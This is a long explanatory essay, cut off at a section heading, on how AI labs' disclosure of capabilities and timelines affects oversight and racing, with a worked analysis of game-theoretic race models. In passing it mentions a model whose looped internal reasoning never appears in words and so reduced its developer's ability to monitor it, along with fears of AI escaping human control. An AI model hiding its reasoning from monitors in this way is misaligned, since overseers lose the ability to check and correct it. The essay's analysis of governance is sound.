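# Public disclosure of AI capabilities and timelines: effects on oversight and on racing

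## What AI companies disclose, and the case for and against telling

Companies that build advanced AI often say publicly how capable their systems are and how soon they expect more powerful ones. Governments, investors, journalists, outside researchers and competing companies follow these statements. A legislator who learns that a risk is closer than she thought may start work on a law, while an engineer at a rival company who learns that a hard problem has a solution may get the budget to work on it. People who study AI governance disagree about which effect is larger, and therefore about how much companies should disclose.

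A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Labs use new models in their own work before releasing them, and may never release some of these internal models. Outsiders therefore learn of the most advanced capabilities late. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) guessed that labs typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. That delay is one form of monitoring lag, the time between a change in a lab's development and when others can observe it.

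Social oversight means scrutiny and control of AI development by governments, courts, outside experts, the press and the public. Adaptation means the steps people take to prepare for a capability, such as fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them. Racing means developing AI faster or less carefully because a rival might get there first. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive stresses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that pacing does not require a halt to training.

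### Four things a lab can reveal

The most familiar kind of disclosure is about what a model can do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had discovered serious security flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers. One of the flaws was 27 years old, and nobody had noticed it before. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* explained that software makers with early access could look for such vulnerabilities in their own code and fix them before similar models spread. Spy agencies that hoard unpatched flaws could infer from the announcement that those flaws would soon be less useful, and rival labs could learn that a language model is capable of finding them, which is useful when deciding what to train next.

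Method disclosure, telling others how a capability came about, is useful to people assessing a model's safety as well as to rivals. In September 2026 Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, discussed reports that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", a technique that loops information through the same layers of the network several times, so that some of the reasoning never appears in words. Competitors could copy the technique, and Olson feared they would. But safety assessors also needed to know about it, because researchers read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing, and OpenAI said that its ability to monitor Astra had decreased.

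A timeline statement is a public forecast or target for when AI will reach some level of capability. In June 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*, OpenAI predicted that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human involvement, would arrive by March 2028. A government can work backwards from such a date when it plans a regulator. An investor can use it to value the company, and a competitor can treat it as a deadline. Timeline statements are also easy to make, because nobody can check one until the date comes.

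Companies can also disclose how safe their models are and how much effort they put into safety. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reported two such figures from Anthropic. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development went to safety work. Its monitoring systems blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its AI agents. Regulators and outside researchers can compare such figures over time or across companies. The figures hardly help a rival build anything, but a rival that learns how little a competitor devotes to safety may feel more comfortable doing the same.

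Actual disclosures tend to mix these kinds. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published a chart of the company's pretraining progress in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. To measure the result, a lab takes a text of *N* tokens (word fragments) that the model has not seen and computes the loss

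L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens).

Lower log-perplexity means better prediction. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know which ones. He also thought a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027.

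That discloses a capability measure and a timeline but does not reveal how the models were built. Pachocki conceded that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarking that labs rarely share such data. Outsiders cannot tell what else either company did with the other's numbers.

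### The channels

The channel an AI company uses to disclose something affects who hears it and how far they can trust it. Labs release new models with system cards that report test results and describe safeguards. Risk reports are longer arguments about how dangerous a lab's models are, sometimes with passages blacked out. Benchmark scores are the quickest to compare, and customers and rivals watch them closely. Most statements about timelines appear in essays and interviews, which reach the press.

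Securities filings are drier, but companies face legal risk if they are false. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, already mentioned a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, weeks before Amodei's public essay drew headlines for mentioning it. Private briefings to ministers, security agencies or selected companies can include details too dangerous to publish, but the public cannot check them.

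### How telling could help, and how it could hurt

Disclosure leads to oversight or adaptation only through several steps:

1. A lab learns something about its models that outsiders don't know.
2. It tells them while there is still time to act.
3. The outsiders notice, understand and believe it.
4. Some of them have the authority or the technical means to respond.
5. They pass a rule, or make a preparation, that would otherwise have come later or never.

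The path to racing is about as long:

1. A lab publishes something its rivals didn't know.
2. The rivals revise a belief about feasibility (the thing can be done), reward (it is worth more than they thought) or position (they are further ahead or behind than they thought).
3. Speed now looks more worthwhile to them, or care more expensive.
4. They have room to go faster, because they have spare money, chips or staff, or safety tests they could shorten.
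5. They use it.

The effect of disclosure on racing is hardest to predict when it reveals where labs stand relative to each other. A lab that learns it is just behind may speed up, while one that learns it is hopelessly behind may give up, and the results of formal models of racing depend on cases like these.

Disclosure may fail to bring oversight because people don't believe it. OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, then released it later that year without disaster. When OpenAI and Anthropic issued new warnings in June 2026, both had just announced preliminary filings for stock market listings. Daily Sabah quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus as saying that the talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing", and reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Engineers at rival companies can tell a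 real advance from a sales pitch more easily than legislators can. A true statement that sounds like hype could therefore produce racing without oversight, the worst possible outcome.

### Anthropic's early policy

Anthropic once wrote the fear of racing into its policy. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that the company generally does not publish research that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The company was also cautious about demonstrating capabilities. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of deploying it, and began to deploy it only once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

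A company can keep rivals from copying a method by withholding papers, so withholding the model too makes sense only if seeing a capability is enough to change what rivals do (the feasibility step in the list above). Anthropic had reason to worry about that step, since the same document warned that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems.

A company that sells frontier models can't keep their capabilities secret for long, because every release demonstrates them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading lab can pull competitors towards better safety practices, and that it improves public oversight by sharing detailed analyses of risk. He also grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field." The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that Anthropic draws others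 into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if the leading lab's safety standard is still too low.

Anthropic has become much more open, at least about measurements. When it published its September 2026 figures, it said that labs should do all they can to narrow the gap between what they know and what the public knows, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *אנתרופיק מציגה*. This doesn't strictly contradict the 2023 policy, because rivals can learn something about a lab's position from a loss curve or a share of computing power, but very little about its methods.

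### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would intensify the race to build it, but he had changed his mind by the time he published his 2025 post.

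Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep the system secret for longer than the usual few months, while using it to build stronger ones. They would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and being shut down. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a system that has the wrong goals but that the people in charge believe is safe. If they got the goals right, those few people would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

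He disputes the fourth step in the racing list because he now thinks rivals "will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless", so an announcement would do little to speed them up. He also doubts the first step in China's case, since he expects its government to find out anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo proposes partial disclosure. Labs would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once their models passed set benchmark scores, they would post their best internal results. They would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models the labs use internally. They would also publish a safety case, a structured argument for why they are not endangering the public, which employees could criticise openly. Labs would keep the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system,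 secure from terrorists. Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he expects disclosure to bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to safety.

### The replies

The sharpest objection to the post came from a commenter who argued that one American lab's openness could teach the others a good deal, since they probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The commenter thought that internal scores, model access and talkative employees would together point rivals to the right research directions and help them raise very large investments. Rivals could also train their own models on the better model's outputs (distillation). The commenter suspected that the disagreement depended on how much openness would speed rivals up.

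The objection is a good one, but it applies more strongly to some parts of Kokotajlo's package than to others. A leaderboard of internal scores reveals what is feasible and where the lab stands. Access to the models lets others distill them, and employees who describe how the lab works could reveal its methods. Someone could accept the leaderboard and still reject the rest of the package.

Another participant answered that the right comparison is a rule that binds every lab. The question is then whether American companies spend more on safety when their American rivals are further behind, and how that weighs against the benefit of involving people outside the industry. The same reply suggested that industry insiders and investors already know roughly what is happening, while the wider public can dismiss it as hype because they have no credible source. If that is right, official disclosure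 would give outsiders a lot without helping rivals much.

The objector also worried that compulsory openness could hurt careful labs most, because a lab that spends heavily on guarding its secrets may also spend heavily on safety. Ideally, information would flow the other way, from reckless labs to careful ones. The objector put the chance that public pressure would reduce safety spending on balance at between 2% and 20%, and suspected that sharing might even slow the field by making algorithmic secrets less worth investing in. The objector considered none of these points decisive. The two came close to agreeing that monitoring, plus a limit on how much each researcher can use the model, would remove much of the danger of misuse.

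Other replies doubted that disclosure would achieve much. One commenter thought progress was so predictable that a lab some months ahead would only be further along on known problems, such as memory and long tasks. Another, discussing the concentration of power, argued that no existing institution can faithfully combine the wishes of humanity at scale, so going public would probably end with the US government taking control. This objection concerns the fourth step towards oversight, because an informed public still needs an institution able to act for it.

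### Telling everything, or only some of it

The AI Futures Project has since gone further with *Plan A*, which *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI. Its main mechanism is total research transparency. Roughly, everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and can run the same experiments. Weights and customer data stay protected. If one party dislikes what another is doing, they discuss it and perhaps ban it.

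Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and her best argument comes from that job. Outside assessors currently have to say in advance why each piece of information matters to a risk, which leaves no room for dangers nobody has thought of. Under total transparency they could just look, and so could researchers at competing labs, who know best what to look for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) she adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI might escape human control, so an auditor's verdict is worth little unless others can examine the evidence. (Even deep access may not secure this: METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic had some key findings redacted, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted.)

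Cotra concedes that the proposal would eliminate nearly all of the companies' intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead. It would also disclose every method that Anthropic once withheld. The proposal relies on the treaty to guard against racing, because the parties who learn the methods have agreed to limits on using them. Publishing the same material without the treaty would lack that safeguard.

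*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* predicts that governments will take over AGI development. It proposes that they keep capability work secret but publish the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend. The paper argues that alignment methods only lower the chance of losing control of AI and don't help anyone train a bigger model, so a country benefits when its adversaries have them too.

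Some safety methods also make better products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The proposal acknowledges this, and would redact the parts useful for capabilities where possible and accept a small strategic disadvantage where it isn't. That seems reasonable for monitoring tools and tests, but it undercuts the claim that publication brings no strategic disadvantage. Anthropic's 2023 document already described alignment techniques of this sort as often economically valuable. The proposal also leaves a gap in oversight, because outsiders can't judge whether a safety method is adequate without knowing what the model it restrains can do.

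Two other proposals concern timing. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would forbid labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that if a lab doesn't trust a model's safeguards enough to let customers use it, the lab should be even less willing to let it train the next one. The public version could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that adversaries couldn't use it to catch up. Patel thinks the rule would get governments' attention and reduce racing. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, argues for something similar because the lag between internal and public models itself intensifies the race. Part of any reduction in racing, though, would come from Patel's mandatory wait, regardless of who could see the model.

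*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how the field of computer security came to reject secrecy as a main defence, partly because it creates a false sense of safety. Researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the developer privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Anthropic's early access programme for Mythos roughly follows that order. This approach suits capabilities that threaten systems someone can repair. But nobody can issue a patch to stop AI from speeding up AI research, so the private stage would have no obvious end in that case.

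### What would tell the two effects apart

A lab that moves faster after a competitor's announcement may have planned to do so months before, or it may be responding to lost customers rather than to the news itself, since most capability news arrives with a product. Budgets, launch dates and testing schedules from before and after the announcement can help show why the lab sped up, as can emails and testimony in which managers give their reasons. The effect of the news is easier to isolate when a disclosure comes without a product, as OpenAI's perplexity chart did.

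It would also help to know who was surprised by a published result. If rivals had already guessed it and legislators had not, publishing it should mostly help oversight. Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are already at full capacity can also be checked. A lab with no spare chips or staff can speed up only by cutting something, so a falling share of computing power for safety, or shorter testing before release, would be evidence against his claim.

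Evidence that disclosure helps oversight has to show a law, an investigation or a repair that used the disclosed information and came sooner because of it. Hearings and headlines are weaker evidence, since they show only that people noticed. Labs choose what to announce and when, so leaks and legally required disclosures deserve extra weight because their timing is less likely to have suited the company.

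## Models in which rivals know, or do not know, each other's strength

When a lab publishes a test score, its rivals learn whether they are ahead, behind or level. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how that knowledge affects safety. According to its abstract, the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own, but the algebra supports a narrower claim.

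### The 2013 model

Suppose *n* teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

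A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the payoff of 0 assumes a disaster hurts every team equally.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness, since a team that drops every precaution gains one point. If μ is 2, a strong team can be so far ahead that its rivals can't catch it even by dropping every precaution. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat a fully careful leader by giving up a little more than half of its own precautions.

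Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under each of three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the no-information case, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s − (1 − e)s = es more than losing, so the expected gain is εes/μ. The cost is that its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

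s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

With private information, each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others'. Stronger teams end up with higher scores, so a team wins when all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. The same balancing of gain and cost gives the equation e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Its solution is

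s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. They rarely win, so they lose little by making a win less safe.

With public information, everyone knows everything, and only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ, so its payoff would be slightly less than s − Δ. By letting the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Undercutting doesn't pay as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can afford to be exactly that careful:

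s = Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than e.

The disaster risk is the average of 1 − s for the winning team, taken over all the capabilities that chance could have dealt:

- No information: 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en, otherwise 0.
- Private information: 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1, otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ].
- Public information: 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e. Otherwise add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] to that.

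### Two teams, worked through

When two bitter rivals (e = 1) race with a wide range of capability (μ = 2), each step towards more information makes the race more dangerous. If neither rival knows either capability, each chooses s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1 and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/2. The better of two random draws averages two thirds of the range, here 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the gap between them, up to a maximum of 1. The gap is larger than 1 in a quarter of cases. Over all cases, safety averages 7/12 and the risk is 5/12.

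If the rivals dislike each other less (e = 0.5) and skill matters less (μ = 0.5), they choose s = 0.5 with no information, and the risk is 0.50. With private information, they choose s = x/1.5. The winner's capability averages 1/3, so the risk is 0.78. With public information, they choose s = Δ/0.5. The gap averages 1/6, so safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 0.67. This time the rivals are safer when they know each other's capability than when each knows only its own.

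Changing one number at a time shows what causes the reversal.

| Enmity e | Skill range μ | Risk, no information | Risk, private | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Public information becomes the safer of the two only when enmity is lower and the range of skill is also narrower. A narrower range of skill alone produces an exact tie.

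Enmity affects the two cases very differently. Under public information, safety is Δ/e, so halving enmity doubles it, because the runner-up can see that undercutting the leader on safety would be dangerous and doesn't mind losing enough to try. Under private information with two teams, safety is x/(1 + e), so halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises it by only a third. Lower enmity does little to stop the weakest teams from gambling, since they expect to lose, and each slightly stronger team then cuts corners to stay ahead of those just below it.

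As the range of skill, μ, widens, risk falls faster with private information than with public information. With private information, only weak teams are reckless, and a weak team wins only if all the others are also weak. With n teams, the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. With public information, the danger comes from a close race, and the chance of one shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. Private information is therefore safer when skill varies a lot. For two teams with e = 0.5, the two risks are equal at μ = 5/3, and public information is safer below that.

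### An information hazard, with conditions

Armstrong and colleagues call their result an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The label fits when rivals are bitter and their skill varies widely, but "more information is more dangerous" is too strong as a general statement.

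The only ranking that holds throughout is that risk is lowest under total ignorance, when teams don't know even their own strength. In the first example, learning one's own capability adds 0.33 to the risk, and learning the rival's adds another 0.08. A rule about publication can affect only the 0.08, because a lab knows its own test results whether or not it publishes them. The 2013 paper described real teams as close to total ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Labs now track their progress in some detail, as OpenAI's perplexity chart shows.

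The risks are also averages, and the risk varies widely between pairs of teams. Suppose e is still 1 and μ is still 2. If the two capabilities are 1.6 and 1.5, the winner's risk is 20% when neither team knows the other's capability and 90% when both capabilities are public. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, the risk is 40% without public information and zero with it. Public information makes the race safer for exactly half of all possible pairs, those in which the runner-up has less than half the leader's capability. It raises the average risk only because it makes close races so much more dangerous.

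The paper's practical advice is more careful than its abstract. It suggests encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. A footnote adds that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach any agreement. Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know, so disclosure that builds trust could be worthwhile even if the information itself directly increases the risk.

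Adding teams always increases the danger in the no-information and public cases. In the private case, it can reduce the danger if μ is large enough, because a weak team is then less likely to beat all the others. In the 2013 model, secrecy has the greatest advantage when there are many labs of very unequal strength.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the higher score always wins, even if the lead is minuscule. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with one that leaves room for luck. They consider two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and they keep capability, safety and enmity as before. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first one wins with probability

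exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a lead turns into a win. A side whose score is 0.1 higher wins 50% of the time at m = 0, 62% at m = 5, 73% at m = 10 and 88% at m = 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the 2013 model.

Luck makes corner-cutting less attractive, because giving up some safety no longer guarantees a win. If two rivals are equally capable and know it, cutting safety by ε near a tie raises the chance of winning by εm/4. Winning is worth es more than losing, where e is enmity and s is the safety level. The expected loss from lower safety is ε/2, since each side wins half the time. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(em), capped at 1. With enmity of 0.9, the rivals choose a safety level of 0.11 at m = 20, 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.74 at m = 3. Below about m = 2.2 they take every precaution.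 The 2013 model predicts zero safety for the same pair.

Luck also adds danger, because it lets weaker competitors, which tend to be the reckless ones, win more often. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the balance between these effects depends on what the states know. When capabilities are public, evenly matched states quickly become careful as luck matters more, and states that are far apart had little reason to cut corners in the first place. When capabilities are private, a weak state doesn't know whether its rival is weak too, so it keeps taking risks, and these succeed more often when luck matters more. A strong state can't be sure it is far enough ahead to be careful.

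Private information is therefore the most dangerous condition in moderately decisive races, and public information is the most dangerous only in highly decisive ones. In the simulation that the paper plots, where the range of skill is μ = 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the switch happens at a decisiveness of m = 6. With that range, two rivals differ in skill by 0.48 on average. If rivals that far apart take equal precautions, the stronger one wins about 95% of the time at m = 6. At these settings, then, public information becomes more dangerous than private information only when luck has almost no effect on who wins.

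The paper proves that the no-information case is at least as safe as the private one at every level of decisiveness, that risk in both cases rises with decisiveness unless the risk is already zero, and that the ranking of private and public information depends on *m*. The switch at 6 comes from a numerical solution for one choice of μ and enmity, and other choices would move it. In the limit of no luck, the 2013 formulas give almost exactly the same risk, about 0.495, for private and public information at these settings. The penalty for openness in this example is therefore confined to races that are very decisive but still involve some luck.

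(The paper also gives a condition for when public information is riskier in a race without luck. It prints one term as a cube that should be a square. For two teams and μ of at least 1 + e, the 2013 formulas give μ > [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e).)

### When losers can cause disasters too

Emery-Xu and colleagues' other change is to let the loser's safety affect the outcome. They replace the winner's safety with a weighted average of both competitors' safety, with weight γ (between 0.5 and 1) on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. This suits AI better than the original assumption that only the winner's safety matters, since a lab in second place also trains and deploys powerful models.

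Risk rises as the loser's share grows. Each side receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer, much as countries do too little about pollution that drifts across borders. In a fully decisive race with no information and the same settings as before, equilibrium safety falls from 0.80 when only the winner counts to 0.44 when both count equally. Risk also rises because the loser is likely to be the weaker and less careful side. In the simulations, risk rises in the private and public cases too.

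In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable competitors, who then have a reason to neglect safety. They recommend encouraging these competitors to be careful, for example by arranging for others to share safety knowledge with them. Neither model includes this kind of disclosure. A published safety technique changes how much performance a team must give up to be safe, whereas teams in these models only learn how their capabilities compare.

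### Cases from the Cold War

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. When the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States discovered that it was in a close race. It hurried its delayed satellite programme and reached orbit within four months. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, everyone knows that most countries are far behind the nuclear powers, and few try to catch up. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and didn't set off a race.

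The paper's example of secrecy making a race worse is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with 40 American ones. The paper argues that the United States had built up as a laggard would because it had no reliable information.

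The timing only partly fits, because most of the build-up to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 came after the United States had found out that it was ahead. The South African case is also awkward, because the paper classes it as a small gap with a capable leader, although the rivals it discusses are the two superpowers. The cases show that governments can behave in the ways the model describes, but they were picked as illustrations and don't show how often governments do so.

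The Manhattan Project is a more useful example because it shows decisiveness changing over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on several sides were still publishing important results. By 1942, publication had stopped, and the American and British governments could predict fairly well how long a bomb would take. Spending rose steeply, and the project went ahead with its first test even though Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. There were other changes in those years too, the most important being the United States' entry into the war.

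### How decisive is the AI race?

The choice between openness and secrecy in these models depends heavily on decisiveness, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confident the competitors are. Competitors who believe that progress will be fast and that they understand what drives it probably also believe that a small lead will decide the race.

Timeline statements therefore have a different role from test scores, which show the gap between rivals. A confident forecast, such as OpenAI's date for recursive self-improvement, may persuade rivals that the race is nearly over and that every gain in speed matters. In the model, that belief would lead them to cut corners even if they learned nothing about each other's positions. The paper warns against hype for this reason. Its example in 2023 was excitement about language models, which it contrasted with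 a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass people at all work tasks by 2060.

That example no longer fits well, and their own argument now gives some support to private knowledge. They recommend public knowledge for new and uncertain technologies, and private knowledge for the last stages of a race or a well-understood field. Labs that can plot their progress on a smooth curve seem closer to the second description. If AI systems soon help to build their successors, a lab could also turn a small lead into a larger one, which is close to what high decisiveness means. But labs still meet surprises, such as Anthropic's pretraining delay, and Pachocki could not say which abilities the next gains would bring. Someone who expects rapid self-improvement has more reason to fear openness between evenly matched labs than someone who expects a long, uneven competition.

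### Market structure without information

A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, without considering what they know about their rivals. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

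The abstract lists technology, market structure, resource limits and institutions as factors, but not what firms know about each other's capabilities. In this model, firms race because they have rivals, so dangerous racing can start without any public disclosure.

Information seems to matter when firms make commitments. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Competitors can respond to such a commitment only if they can see it and believe it, and an unexplained pause would not be enough. Disclosing a lab's plans and safety spending is more useful here than disclosing its position in the race.

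### Do the assumptions describe 2026?

The models of 2013 and 2023 have each competitor choose its level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, call the 2013 model and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues static for this reason, and offer an alternative in which firms watch each other and adjust over time. Labs today release AI models every few months and can revise their plans after each release, so the single choice is probably the most serious mismatch between these models and reality. In a one-shot game, learning that a rival is close can only make a team more tempted to undercut it, but in a repeated game it could also let two labs check that both are holding back.

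The assumption of a single winner also describes today's market poorly, since several labs sell frontier models at once and earn money from being second or third. It may still describe what labs expect, because a lab that believes the first superintelligence will make every other lab irrelevant is racing for a single prize, whatever its current sales. The enmity parameter *e* partly accounts for what losers can still earn, because a loser that keeps a good business has a higher payoff and so a lower *e*. Lower enmity reduces risk in every case and strengthens the argument for public information.

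The competitors in the 2013 and 2023 models have no regulator. Real labs have some oversight, but nobody overseeing them sets their pace. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the accord contains no penalties and sets no limit on speed. The labs therefore remain largely free to choose between speed and care.

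Neither model includes a regulator, and only the competitors receive information. The results can therefore show when telling rivals is harmful or helpful, but the models exclude the benefits of social oversight and adaptation, such as legislators reading test scores or software companies repairing their code. A finding that public information raises risk by 0.08 would have to be weighed against whatever an informed government could do with the same facts.

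The models also leave out some of disclosure's effects on racing. A disclosure can change what rivals believe about whether the technology is possible and what it is worth, as well as who is ahead, but everyone in these models already knows the first two. Competitors also can't leave the race or raise more money, and Emery-Xu and colleagues mention fixed budgets as a limitation. An announcement that persuaded investors to fund a new competitor would increase the danger, but neither set of formulas includes this effect.

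Both models assume that taking care slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also holds that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. The assumption is sound for a long testing period before release, but weaker for safety methods that also improve the product, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. A lab that decides to be careful late in a race may then find that the methods it needs don't exist, however much it is willing to slow down.

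Publishing methods may also have different effects from publishing positions. If labs in the 2013 model shared everything they knew, their capabilities would become equal, and labs that know they are equal take no precautions. Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for an ideal case in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead by speeding up, so they all slow down. The results differ because a lab in the 2013 model can still gain a private lead by rushing after it has shared its findings. Gan accepts that in practice publication would be delayed and labs would withhold some research, which would restore part of the incentive to race.

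In these models, public information is exact and true, and it reaches everyone at once. A real lab may exaggerate to discourage rivals, as Soviet leaders did, or keep quiet to avoid alerting them. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real competitors decide for themselves what to reveal and may spy on each other, but leave both to later work. Their formulas also don't cover a lab that publishes its position while its rivals stay silent. OpenAI was in that situation for the twelve days between Pachocki's chart and Anthropic's reply.

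## Models in which rivals can watch each other and slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from that exchange and ask why coordination is so hard and what it would take. The one-shot models can't be used to answer these questions, because the players in them can't react to their rivals.

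### Two firms that can each stop for good

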